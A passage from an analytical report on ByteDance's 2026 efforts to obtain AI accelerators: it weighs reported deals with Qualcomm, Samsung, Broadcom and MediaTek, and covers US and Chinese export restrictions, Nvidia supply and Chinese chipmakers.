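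ByteDance said that information about its in-house chip project was inaccurate, TechNode reports, while Samsung declined to comment on the talks. The American Bazaar describes ByteDance's statement as a denial of the reports, but the wording TechNode gives is narrower, because a company can call a story inaccurate when only the volume or the date is wrong. Still, ByteDance did not respond to Bloomberg's and Reuters' questions about Broadcom and Qualcomm, so its objection here is a reason to treat the Samsung figures with extra caution.

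Reuters evidently still trusted the basic claim, since it repeated in June that ByteDance was developing an inference chip. Neither company has confirmed that the samples arrived. ByteDance had to order the wafers by about the end of July to meet the target of 100,000 chips in 2026, which left little room for delay.

In May 2026, Bloomberg's sources said that ByteDance had finished an in-house chip design and wanted Qualcomm's help to take it into production. If this was SeedChip, the Samsung plan had probably slipped or changed, because ByteDance should already have been testing samples by late May. It may have been a different chip.

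### Qualcomm: a deal in May, talks in June

Qualcomm, like MediaTek, mainly sells smartphone chips. On 26 May 2026, Bloomberg reported that Qualcomm had reached a deal to supply ByteDance with millions of ASICs to support its AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks for users. The arrangement also included help with ByteDance's own finished chip design, which Bloomberg learned from a separate source, according to Quartz.

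Bloomberg's story apparently included neither a price nor a delivery date. The Next Web's *The Qualcomm-ByteDance ASIC deal works around US export controls by design* (2026) adds that deliveries should grow through 2026 and 2027, but gives no source. Qualcomm declined to comment and ByteDance did not reply to Bloomberg. Singh wrote the same day, in *Qualcomm strikes AI chip deal with TikTok owner ByteDance, Bloomberg News reports* (2026), that Reuters could not independently verify the report.

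Four weeks later, Reuters' own sources described a less settled arrangement. In *Qualcomm in talks to provide custom chip-design services to ByteDance, sources say* (2026), four people said on 24 June that Qualcomm and ByteDance were still negotiating. Three of them said it was unclear whether the talks would lead to a finished design, and that ByteDance could still choose other partners.

The most likely explanation for the two reports is that ByteDance and Qualcomm had agreed on the outline of a deal in May and were still working out the terms in June, though no published document settles this. It is less likely that Bloomberg's deal was for chips and the June talks were for a separate design service, because three of Reuters' sources said Qualcomm was discussing custom chips for ByteDance, which Bloomberg had reported as sold. Reuters also doesn't mention an existing supply contract, which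 it probably would have if its sources had known of one.

In 2024 Reuters's story about Broadcom was firmer than Bloomberg's, so neither agency is regularly ahead of the other. Whether a person close to a negotiation calls it a deal depends on which part of it they have seen. This matters for MediaTek because Bloomberg called the Qualcomm arrangement a "deal" when other insiders still thought it could fall through, and in October it described MediaTek only as in talks.

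The analyst firm Counterpoint Research goes much further. Its *Qualcomm Unveils Data Center Roadmap At Investor Day 2026* (2026) says Qualcomm announced after its investor day on 24 June that ByteDance would buy large volumes of its off-the-shelf chips, but gives no quotation or date for the announcement. The description has the same two parts as Bloomberg's May story, a large purchase and help with ByteDance's own design, though Bloomberg described the purchased chips as custom. It is therefore probably a loose retelling of that story and should not count as a company confirmation.

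### Video processors and CPUs

One of Reuters' four sources said the talks with Qualcomm concerned video processing units and that mass production was planned to begin by the end of 2026. A video processing unit compresses an uploaded video and converts it into versions for different screens and connection speeds. ByteDance has to do this for every clip on TikTok and Douyin, so a dedicated chip could save it a lot of electricity, though the chip wouldn't run a chatbot.

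Two sources said the custom chips would draw partly on technology from AlphaWave Semi, a specialist in fast connections between chips that Qualcomm acquired in 2025. MediaTek offers data-center customers similar technology with its SerDes blocks.

The year-end date suggests that the video processor was nearly finished when the talks became public. A design sent to the foundry in June could have produced its first wafers between September and November, and mass production could start in December after a short test. Qualcomm could not have designed such a chip from scratch in that time. The video processor may therefore well be the completed in-house design in Bloomberg's report, although no source connects the two.

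ByteDance is also developing a central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose processor that runs a server's operating system and ordinary programs. In a server for AI agents, the accelerator runs the model, while the CPU coordinates the agent's steps and runs tools such as web search. Three people told Chen that ByteDance wanted to finish designing its next CPU by early 2027 and mass-produce it in the second half of that year. One of them said ByteDance had been using an early version since late 2025. Qualcomm's role is to speed up development and help ByteDance secure foundry capacity.

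The CPU schedule is ambitious but possible. Volume production usually begins 6 to 14 months after tape-out, once the first wafers and tests are complete. A tape-out in January 2027 would put the start of volume production between July 2027 and March 2028. Another of Chen's sources said the tape-out might come earlier because ByteDance needs the chip urgently.

ByteDance had reportedly completed a chip design by May, but the design of the next CPU was still not final at the end of June, so the two can't be the same chip. Qualcomm therefore seems to have discussed at least two chips with ByteDance, and reports that mention only "the Qualcomm chip" may not all refer to the same one.

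### How expensive are "millions" of chips?

Qualcomm's revenue targets put a rough limit on the value of the ByteDance order. In June, the company expected its data-center business to bring in $5 billion in the fiscal year ending in September 2027, James reports. Its goal for fiscal 2029 is $15 billion. If revenue in fiscal 2028 falls halfway between those figures, the three years total $30 billion.

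Suppose ByteDance bought two million chips over those three years at $20,000 each, the low end of the price that a broker assumed for MediaTek's chip. It would pay

2,000,000 × $20,000 = $40 billion,

which is more than Qualcomm hopes to earn from all its data-center customers together. At $2,500 each, the same two million chips would cost $5 billion, or a sixth of the total.

So the chips are probably much cheaper than the one the broker expects from MediaTek, or ByteDance will receive them over many more years. A low price would fit a video processor or a small accelerator better than a large inference chip with a lot of memory. Bloomberg's description of them as chips for AI agents doesn't show which kind they are, since an agent uses several kinds of processor.

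The calculation assumes that Qualcomm included ByteDance's orders in its targets. If Qualcomm left them out because it was unsure of getting them, the chips could cost more.

### Qualcomm's chips for China

Qualcomm's closest statement on the subject came from its chief executive, Cristiano Amon, on the sidelines of the investor day. He told Nikkei Asia that Qualcomm had versions of all its data-center products that met the US limits, and that it was "engaged in conversations", but he didn't name ByteDance. His comments confirm that Qualcomm wants to sell this kind of chip in China. That makes Bloomberg's report more plausible but doesn't confirm it.

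Qualcomm's Dragonfly products include accelerators, CPUs, custom chips and connectivity chips, so ByteDance could buy either a standard or a custom accelerator from Qualcomm. A standard chip would arrive sooner and save ByteDance most of the development cost, but would give it less influence over the design.

Qualcomm's standard accelerators also avoid HBM. Counterpoint Research says the AI200, due in late 2026, uses LPDDR, the memory found in phones. LPDDR is slower than HBM but easier to buy. In the AI250, which customers should be able to sample in mid-2027, Qualcomm puts the computing die directly under a stack of LPDDR and joins the two with dense vertical connections. If this works, data will reach the processor much faster, and ByteDance won't have to compete with Nvidia and Google for HBM.

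However, very fast memory could lead to US export restrictions, as it did for Nvidia's H20. Qualcomm claims an "effective" bandwidth of 7.4 petabytes per second for a rack of AI250s, equal to that of 1,850 H20s. Qualcomm may count bandwidth differently from Nvidia, and the Chinese version may be slower. But a chip whose main advantage is fast memory would be an obvious candidate if Washington restricts more chips because of their bandwidth.

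Foundries such as TSMC would have to keep the Qualcomm chips within the computing limits and also overcome the presumption that any modern logic chip is too powerful. According to Quartz, Bloomberg reported that staying within the limits would be enough to avoid regulatory trouble, which leaves out the presumption. For a compact video processor, a low transistor count might overcome that presumption. For a larger chip, much would depend on whether Qualcomm or ByteDance counted as the designer.

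James reports that Qualcomm earned 46% of its 2025 revenue in China, nearly all of it from phone chips. China's market regulator is investigating one of Qualcomm's acquisitions, and Beijing is pressing data centers to buy at least half of their chips from Chinese suppliers. US law may therefore allow ByteDance to buy more Qualcomm chips than the Chinese government would like.

### What has shipped

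Qualcomm began shipping AI processors for cloud data centers in October 2026, according to *Qualcomm (NASDAQ: QCOM) Faces Its First Real Data Center Test On February 2* (Prior, 2026). It expects more than $650 million in data-center revenue for the quarter ending in December. When it reported results on 4 November, it kept its $5 billion target for fiscal 2027 (EconoTimes, *Qualcomm Handset Revenue Falls 26% in Fiscal Fourth Quarter*, 2026). After a $650 million quarter, it would have to average $1.45 billion in each of the next three to reach that target.

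According to Prior, two large cloud customers account for most of the $5 billion target. Qualcomm did not name them when it described the target, but ByteDance could be one of them. In April, Qualcomm (2026) mentioned one "leading hyperscaler custom silicon engagement", with first shipments later in the year. By late June, Qualcomm had custom-chip contracts worth more than $1 billion each with two hyperscalers, according to Counterpoint Research. The second contract became public about a month after Bloomberg's story.

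The other customer is probably Amazon. In September it committed to buying up to $60 billion of Qualcomm hardware through 2036, including several generations of custom AI accelerators (Lilly, 2026, *Qualcomm Strikes Major Amazon AWS Deal For Custom AI Data Center Chips*). This matches Prior's description of long relationships over several generations of chips. If Amazon is one of the two customers, the remaining one could be ByteDance, Meta or Microsoft. Meta and Microsoft have publicly agreed to use other Qualcomm data-center products and might have ordered custom chips too.

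Qualcomm is evidently willing to name customers who agree to be named. Its *Investor Day 2026 Transcript* (2026) includes a recorded message from the head of Humain, a Saudi AI company and Qualcomm's first data-center customer. ByteDance's absence from such announcements is weak evidence against a large contract, because ByteDance keeps its chip projects secret and few American companies would want to advertise a big AI sale to China in 2026.

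The table compares what sources reported about each chip with the known outcome in early December 2026.

| Chip | Partner and reported role | Reported plan | Known outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7-nanometre AI processor | Broadcom, supplier | None | In ByteDance's data centers by June 2024, according to one person |
| 5-nanometre AI processor | Broadcom, designer; TSMC, foundry | No volume; no manufacturing before 2025 | No public confirmation that it exists |
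| SeedChip, for inference | Samsung, foundry and memory supplier | Samples by end of March 2026; at least 100,000 chips in 2026, up to 350,000 over time | No public confirmation of samples or shipments |
| ASICs for AI agents | Qualcomm, supplier | Millions of chips | Qualcomm is shipping AI chips to cloud customers it has not named |
| Video processor | Qualcomm, design partner | Mass production by end of 2026 | No public confirmation |
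| Early in-house CPU | None reported | None | In use since late 2025, according to one person |
| Next in-house CPU | Qualcomm, help with development and foundry capacity | Mass production in second half of 2027 | Not due yet |

Only the 7-nanometre processor and the early CPU were reportedly in use, and each claim comes from one unnamed person. It is not publicly known whether the chips with ambitious published targets met them, but the projects did not necessarily fail. If the sources are right, ByteDance put at least two custom chips into its data centers without announcing them, so it could have done the same with SeedChip.

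Qualcomm's results on 2 February 2027 will show how much its data-center business earned, but may not show whether ByteDance contributed. US companies must disclose any customer that accounts for 10% or more of their revenue. Qualcomm's revenue was $10.3 billion in the September quarter, so even if one customer bought all $650 million of its data-center chips, those purchases would be below 10%.

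### Where MediaTek would fit

Each of the three earlier partners has a role that differs in some way from MediaTek's, so whether MediaTek would replace them depends on the partner. The analysis below is inferred from the reported roles and dates, because neither ByteDance nor MediaTek has explained how the projects fit together.

A MediaTek inference chip might replace SeedChip. ByteDance would have a legal reason for the change, because MediaTek could probably vouch for a chip of its own design under the foundry rule. MediaTek could not replace Samsung as a manufacturer, because it owns no factories, but it could have Samsung make its ByteDance chip.

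MediaTek's business overlaps much more closely with Broadcom's, as the two companies' work for Google shows. If ByteDance abandoned the 5-nanometre project, MediaTek would be taking over work that Broadcom had hoped to do. If that chip entered production, MediaTek could supply its successor, since a chip due in 2028 or 2029 would arrive about when ByteDance needed a new generation. Broadcom would probably keep its other business with ByteDance either way. Huang describes their relationship as mostly about server and networking equipment.

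MediaTek would most likely supplement Qualcomm. *ByteDance Nears MediaTek ASIC Deal* (Prior, 2026) calls the Qualcomm agreement a separate arrangement, and the accounts of Bloomberg's October story do not suggest that ByteDance had cancelled it. Qualcomm's first chips could arrive in 2026 or 2027, whereas the broker expects volume revenue from a MediaTek chip only in early 2029. If Qualcomm's main products for ByteDance turn out to be a video processor and a CPU, MediaTek's chip would also do a different kind of work.

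Using both companies for inference accelerators would cost more, because ByteDance would have to pay for two designs and adapt its software to two kinds of chip. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a custom chip pays for itself after 75,000 units, so two designs would need 150,000 in total. That is a small part of an order for millions, and the second supplier would give ByteDance a better bargaining position and some protection if one chip came late.

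A second supplier would also spread the political risk. The US government can restrict an American company such as Qualcomm by sending it a letter, but it has less legal authority over a Taiwanese chip below the published limits. ByteDance may have wanted MediaTek for that reason, or it may have approached MediaTek because the talks with Qualcomm were going badly. In June, Reuters' sources had left open the possibility of other partners. If ByteDance or its suppliers confirmed a delivery from Qualcomm, trouble in those talks would be a much less likely explanation.

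## Nvidia and Chinese chips in ByteDance's data centers

In late 2026, ByteDance can't get enough accelerators from Nvidia or Huawei. The US and Chinese governments both restrict its access to Nvidia's chips, and Chinese factories don't make enough chips to replace them. If ByteDance could get enough from either company, it would have little reason to buy a deliberately weak chip from MediaTek.

### Spending and demand

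In December 2025, ByteDance's preliminary capital budget for 2026 was about 160 billion yuan ($23 billion), roughly half of it for advanced chips, according to investingLive's *ByteDance plans $23bn AI spending push for 2026* (2025). By May, it was considering spending up to $70 billion. Bloomberg reported that much of the money would come from ByteDance's 2025 profit of roughly $50 billion. Even if ByteDance spent all of that profit on data centers, it would need about $20 billion more from savings or loans to reach $70 billion.

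*ByteDance Proposes $70 B AI Capex, Amplifying Competition with Microsoft*, an unsigned market summary, says the budget could rise to $100 billion in 2027 if economic conditions are good, but describes the figures as preliminary. More recently, in early December 2026, three people told Reuters that they expected total AI investment by Chinese cloud providers to slow, according to AsiaOne's reprint of the story, *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026). The $100 billion figure now looks optimistic, although the three were describing the industry as a whole and ByteDance may be an exception.

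If ByteDance spent half of a $70 billion annual budget on chips, the million MediaTek chips a year in the broker's forecast would take up 57% to 71% of that $35 billion. An order of this size would have to replace many chips from other suppliers, unless the budget kept growing.

ByteDance needs computing power for its recommendation systems, the Seedance video generator, AI agents and Doubao. Doubao has 345 million users, according to Okafor's *ByteDance Plans $70B AI Infrastructure Spend for 2026*. ByteDance also rents out computing power and sells access to its models through its cloud division, Volcano Engine.

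Volcano Engine said in December 2025 that the Doubao models processed more than 50 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. The compliant chip in the earlier example handles at most 1,250 tokens per second, or 108 million a day. At that rate, processing 50 trillion tokens a day would take about 460,000 chips running nonstop. But many newer models use only some of their weights for each token. If the Doubao models used a fifth of theirs, about 93,000 chips would be enough.

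These are rough figures for a hypothetical model. ByteDance would need spare chips for busy hours, and the estimate leaves out video and recommendations. Still, based on this estimate, an order for hundreds of thousands of inference chips seems reasonable for ByteDance.

### Nvidia chips that ByteDance could not use

ByteDance bought more Nvidia chips in 2025 than any other Chinese company, according to three people cited in The Information's *China Is Slowly but Surely Breaking Free From Nvidia*. It stockpiled them because it feared Washington would cut off supplies. Chinese regulators then stopped it from using Nvidia chips in new data centers, two employees said, which left ByteDance with chips it couldn't use.

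The ban was part of a wider campaign. In August 2025 regulators asked Chinese companies to stop ordering Nvidia's AI chips and later pushed them towards Chinese processors, according to The Standard's *Chinese regulators block ByteDance from using Nvidia chips*. The Standard relied on The Information for its account of the ByteDance ban, so the evidence for it still comes from only two employees. The employees mentioned only new data centers, which suggests that ByteDance could keep running the Nvidia chips in its older ones.

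ByteDance planned to spend about 100 billion yuan ($14.3 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2026 if Nvidia could sell the H200 in China, according to GMT8 Press' *ByteDance’s Possible $70 Billion AI Capex Plan*, which cites Reuters. At $30,000 each, that would buy about 476,000 H200s. The 100 billion yuan is more than the roughly 80 billion yuan for all advanced chips in the December budget, so ByteDance probably intended to buy the H200s on top of its original plan.

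Few H200s arrived, although AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the US Commerce Department approved the sale of 879,000 H200s and comparable AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. Four buyers that the Pentagon links to the Chinese military account for 272,000 of the approved chips. ByteDance is not one of the four, and the article doesn't give its share of the rest.

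In July a Commerce Department official told Congress that "very few" of the chips had shipped. Reuters has since reported that several large Chinese internet companies received about 10,000 H200s each. If ByteDance was one of them, it got about 2% of the number its planned budget would have bought. Nvidia now says it has stopped shipping H200s to China.

### The RTX Pro 5500

Chinese companies have also tried to buy the RTX Pro 5500, an Nvidia card for professional workstations that complies with US export limits. In September 2026, the Chinese government signalled that it could allow some companies to buy a new Nvidia workstation chip, according to two people cited in Liu's *China Weighs Allowing Purchases of New Nvidia Chips by ByteDance, Alibaba*.

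Tom's Hardware's *China’s tech giants drop $35 billion on export-compliant Nvidia RTX Pro 5500* reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of the cards for over $35 billion by 20 October. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's sources put the total at $70 billion, at $11,000 per card. They expected Nvidia to deliver only about 1% of the cards over the next few months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order*. That is about 64,000 of 6.4 million cards, to be shared among ByteDance and the other buyers.

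The orders probably exceed real demand, since a company that expects to receive a small part of its order has good reason to ask for more than it needs. The jump from $35 billion to $70 billion may also come from different sources, because Reuters reported the first figure and Bloomberg the second.

Even so, the orders are good evidence that Chinese internet companies want large numbers of compliant chips, and a MediaTek chip for ByteDance would have to be compliant too. At $20,000, the low end of the broker's range, the MediaTek chip would cost almost twice as much as the Nvidia card in those orders. ByteDance would presumably pay that only if the MediaTek chip ran its models considerably better, for instance because it had more or faster memory, or if Nvidia still couldn't deliver.

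### Data centers abroad

Chinese companies mainly used Nvidia's best chips by renting them. AsiaOne reports that they trained their most advanced models in rented data centers outside China, mostly in Southeast Asia. Okafor writes that ByteDance was also securing computing capacity abroad. None of the reports on Beijing's restrictions mentions a ban on renting Nvidia chips in other countries.

The November 2026 US rule restricting such rentals also requires data centers abroad that serve Chinese companies to identify their users. Nvidia and other sellers face extra licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The Associated Press report carried by ABC News says the rule took effect immediately, whereas Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting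 Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) gives a 90-day delay, which seems to be the grace period for existing providers.

*Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Nvidia had already told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China. A provider that depended mainly on ByteDance would have to find other customers or risk losing its supply of Nvidia chips.

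In its guidance of 31 May, BIS (2026) allowed genuine data-center operators to keep using and servicing chips already in place until further notice. But the guidance predates the November rule on rentals, so it doesn't guarantee that an operator can keep renting those chips to ByteDance.

Two smaller Chinese AI companies have already felt the effects. Z.AI fell behind schedule with its next main model, and Moonshot AI warned that the time between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year. ByteDance has far more money and its own data centers, so it should cope better.

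The table sets out what each government allows in early December 2026, as far as published rules and press reports show.

| Chips for ByteDance | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 in China | Licence required; Nvidia has stopped shipping | Reported ban on Nvidia chips in new data centers |
| Nvidia RTX Pro 5500 in China | Complies with the export limits | Government signalled it could allow some purchases |
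| Nvidia's best chips, bought for a data center abroad | Licence required, normally refused | No reported ban |
| Nvidia's best chips, rented abroad | Licence required above a limit for each data center | No reported ban |
| Huawei and Cambricon chips in China | Indirect limits, through factory equipment and memory | Encouraged |
| MediaTek chip below the US limits, in China | Allowed if the foundry accepts MediaTek as the designer | Unclear |

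### Huawei, Cambricon and Iluvatar

ByteDance has bought AI chips from Huawei and Cambricon for years. It plans to continue while spending more on its own chips, according to two people cited by AsiaOne. The article doesn't report quantities for either supplier or what ByteDance uses their chips for. ByteDance hasn't decided how much of its 2027 Nvidia budget to move to Chinese chips because it is waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the new rules.

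Iluvatar CoreX of Shanghai may become ByteDance's third Chinese supplier. Until recently the company sold almost entirely to government buyers, according to The Next Web's *ByteDance is in talks to buy AI chips from China’s Iluvatar CoreX* (2026). In June, Reuters' sources described talks between the two companies and expected Iluvatar to ship at least 50,000 chips to ByteDance in 2026. The Standard reports that ByteDance would use most of them for inference.

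Lv and Chen (2026), in *ByteDance Is in Talks to Buy Iluvatar AI Chips, Sources Say*, also give a figure of 50,000. They report that the talks cover two product lines, Zhikai for inference and Tiangai for training, and that ByteDance has separated its training-chip suppliers from its inference-chip suppliers. This separation makes it easier to add a supplier such as Iluvatar or MediaTek, because an inference chip doesn't have to work closely with the Nvidia chips that train a model.

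The reports differ on whether ByteDance had already bought Iluvatar processors. Two people told the *South China Morning Post* that it had quietly bought tens of thousands at a favourable price, whereas Reuters, like Lv and Chen, described only talks. ByteDance may have bought a first batch and then negotiated for more. As with Qualcomm, people close to the same arrangement may also have disagreed about whether it counted as a deal.

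An order of 50,000 chips would be only half of ByteDance's reported minimum for SeedChip in 2026. ByteDance's willingness to negotiate with such a small supplier suggests that Huawei and Cambricon couldn't deliver enough. The *South China Morning Post* reports that ByteDance was also talking to other Chinese chipmakers. Analysts say Biren, MetaX, Moore Threads and Enflame are among the smaller companies trying to win its orders.

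### What limits Chinese supply

The Standard reports that Chinese companies took nearly 41% of China's market for AI accelerator servers in 2025. In May 2026 Tencent's chief strategy officer, James Mitchell, expected Chinese AI chips to become available in large quantities in the second half of the year. Production may well have grown since then, but in December AsiaOne's sources said it was still too low to meet demand.

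The Chinese foundry SMIC lacks the most advanced lithography machines, so it has to print the finest layers of its 7-nanometre chips in several passes. This takes longer and makes errors more likely, so each production line produces fewer working chips. SMIC has also faced limits on expanding its output.

Some Chinese AI chips came from Taiwan until recently. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026) cites a person with direct knowledge who told Reuters that several Chinese designers could still use TSMC's 7-nanometre process before 19 November 2026. TSMC has since halted affected orders on 16-nanometre and more advanced processes unless the customer has a US licence. It generally limits these customers to 28- and 40-nanometre chips without HBM or advanced packaging. Such chips are far too weak for large AI models.

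The Straits Times doesn't name the designers affected. Iluvatar could be one of them, because its first training chip, announced in 2021, was made using TSMC's 7-nanometre process. If such companies move to SMIC, they will compete with Huawei for the same production lines, and China's total supply will fall.

The change may also block ByteDance's own designs, since Samsung too has suspended some shipments to Chinese customers. ByteDance's main rivals face similar problems with foreign foundries, because Alibaba has its own chip unit, T-Head, and Tencent backs Enflame. All three companies are now shifting spending towards Chinese suppliers, and Huawei is already Tencent's largest.

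The Straits Times reports that MediaTek is on the US government's list of approved chip designers, which includes no company from mainland China. MediaTek therefore shouldn't need the temporary status that expires in 2027. TSMC is checking orders that come through intermediaries, including companies in Taiwan, so it would probably look closely at how much of the design came from ByteDance. But a chip that MediaTek designs itself is now one of the few ways for ByteDance to get a custom accelerator from a modern foreign factory, which makes the deal more valuable to ByteDance than it was in October.

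Memory is another bottleneck, because US rules restrict sales of HBM to China and Chinese memory makers have much less experience making it. Huawei announced in September 2025 that it would use its own HBM in two versions of its Ascend 950 chip, the 950PR, planned for early 2026, and the 950DT, planned for the end of 2026. The table compares Huawei's announced figures with those of the compliant chip from the earlier example, using the same model with 100 gigabytes of weights.

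| | Example MediaTek chip | Ascend 950PR | Ascend 950DT |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 2,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Memory bandwidth, gigabytes per second | 4,000 | 1,600 | 4,000 |
| Top speed for one user, words per second | 40 | 16 | 40 |
| Top speed for all users together, words per second | 1,250 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

The 950PR is well suited to processing long questions and the example chip is well suited to generating answers, so ByteDance could usefully combine the two. The 950DT would match the example chip's memory speed and have four times its computing power. If ByteDance could buy as many 950DTs as it wanted at a reasonable price, it would have little technical reason to use the MediaTek chip in China.

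Software slows the switch from Nvidia to Chinese chips. ByteDance's engineers have years of experience with Nvidia's programming tools, but Huawei, Cambricon and Iluvatar each have their own. Engineers have to adapt a model to each type of chip, test its answers and repeat much of the work when the model changes. A MediaTek chip would add another set of tools.

Adapting models to Chinese chips is easier to justify for inference than for training, because ByteDance can adapt a finished model once and then run it on thousands of chips. Industry executives and analysts told Reuters that relying on Chinese chips could slow AI model development, with no guarantee that the gap with Nvidia would narrow.

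### Would Beijing allow a MediaTek chip?

No published rule or report makes clear whether China's restrictions would cover a chip that MediaTek designed in Taiwan for ByteDance. Reports of the ban on ByteDance mention only Nvidia. In November 2025, Reuters also reported a broader ban on foreign AI chips in new data centers with state funding. That ban would affect ByteDance only in data centers that had received such funding, and Reuters didn't say how officials would classify a Taiwanese chip.

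A chip made in Taiwan doesn't count as domestic for this purpose, even though Beijing claims Taiwan as part of China. In April 2025 China's semiconductor industry association advised importers to list the wafer factory's location as a chip's origin for tariff purposes. By that rule, Nvidia chips made in TSMC's Taiwan factories are also Taiwanese, yet regulators restricted Nvidia's chips. They evidently cared more about the supplier than about where the chips were made.

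Chinese regulators would have more reason to accept the chip as domestic if ByteDance's engineers had designed its computing circuits, but the US rule could then lead the foundry to refuse to make it.

Beijing might accept a MediaTek chip even if it regards the chip as foreign. It reportedly wants at least half of the chips in data centers to come from Chinese suppliers, which leaves room for others, and its openness to the RTX Pro 5500 suggests that it makes exceptions when supplies are short. But by the time a MediaTek chip arrives in 2028 or 2029, Huawei may be able to make many more accelerators, which would give Beijing less reason to allow imports.

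ByteDance could avoid the question by using the MediaTek chips outside China, since US rules also allow chips below the performance limits there. Huawei's chips would be riskier abroad, because the US Bureau of Industry and Security warned in May 2025 that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world could violate US export rules.
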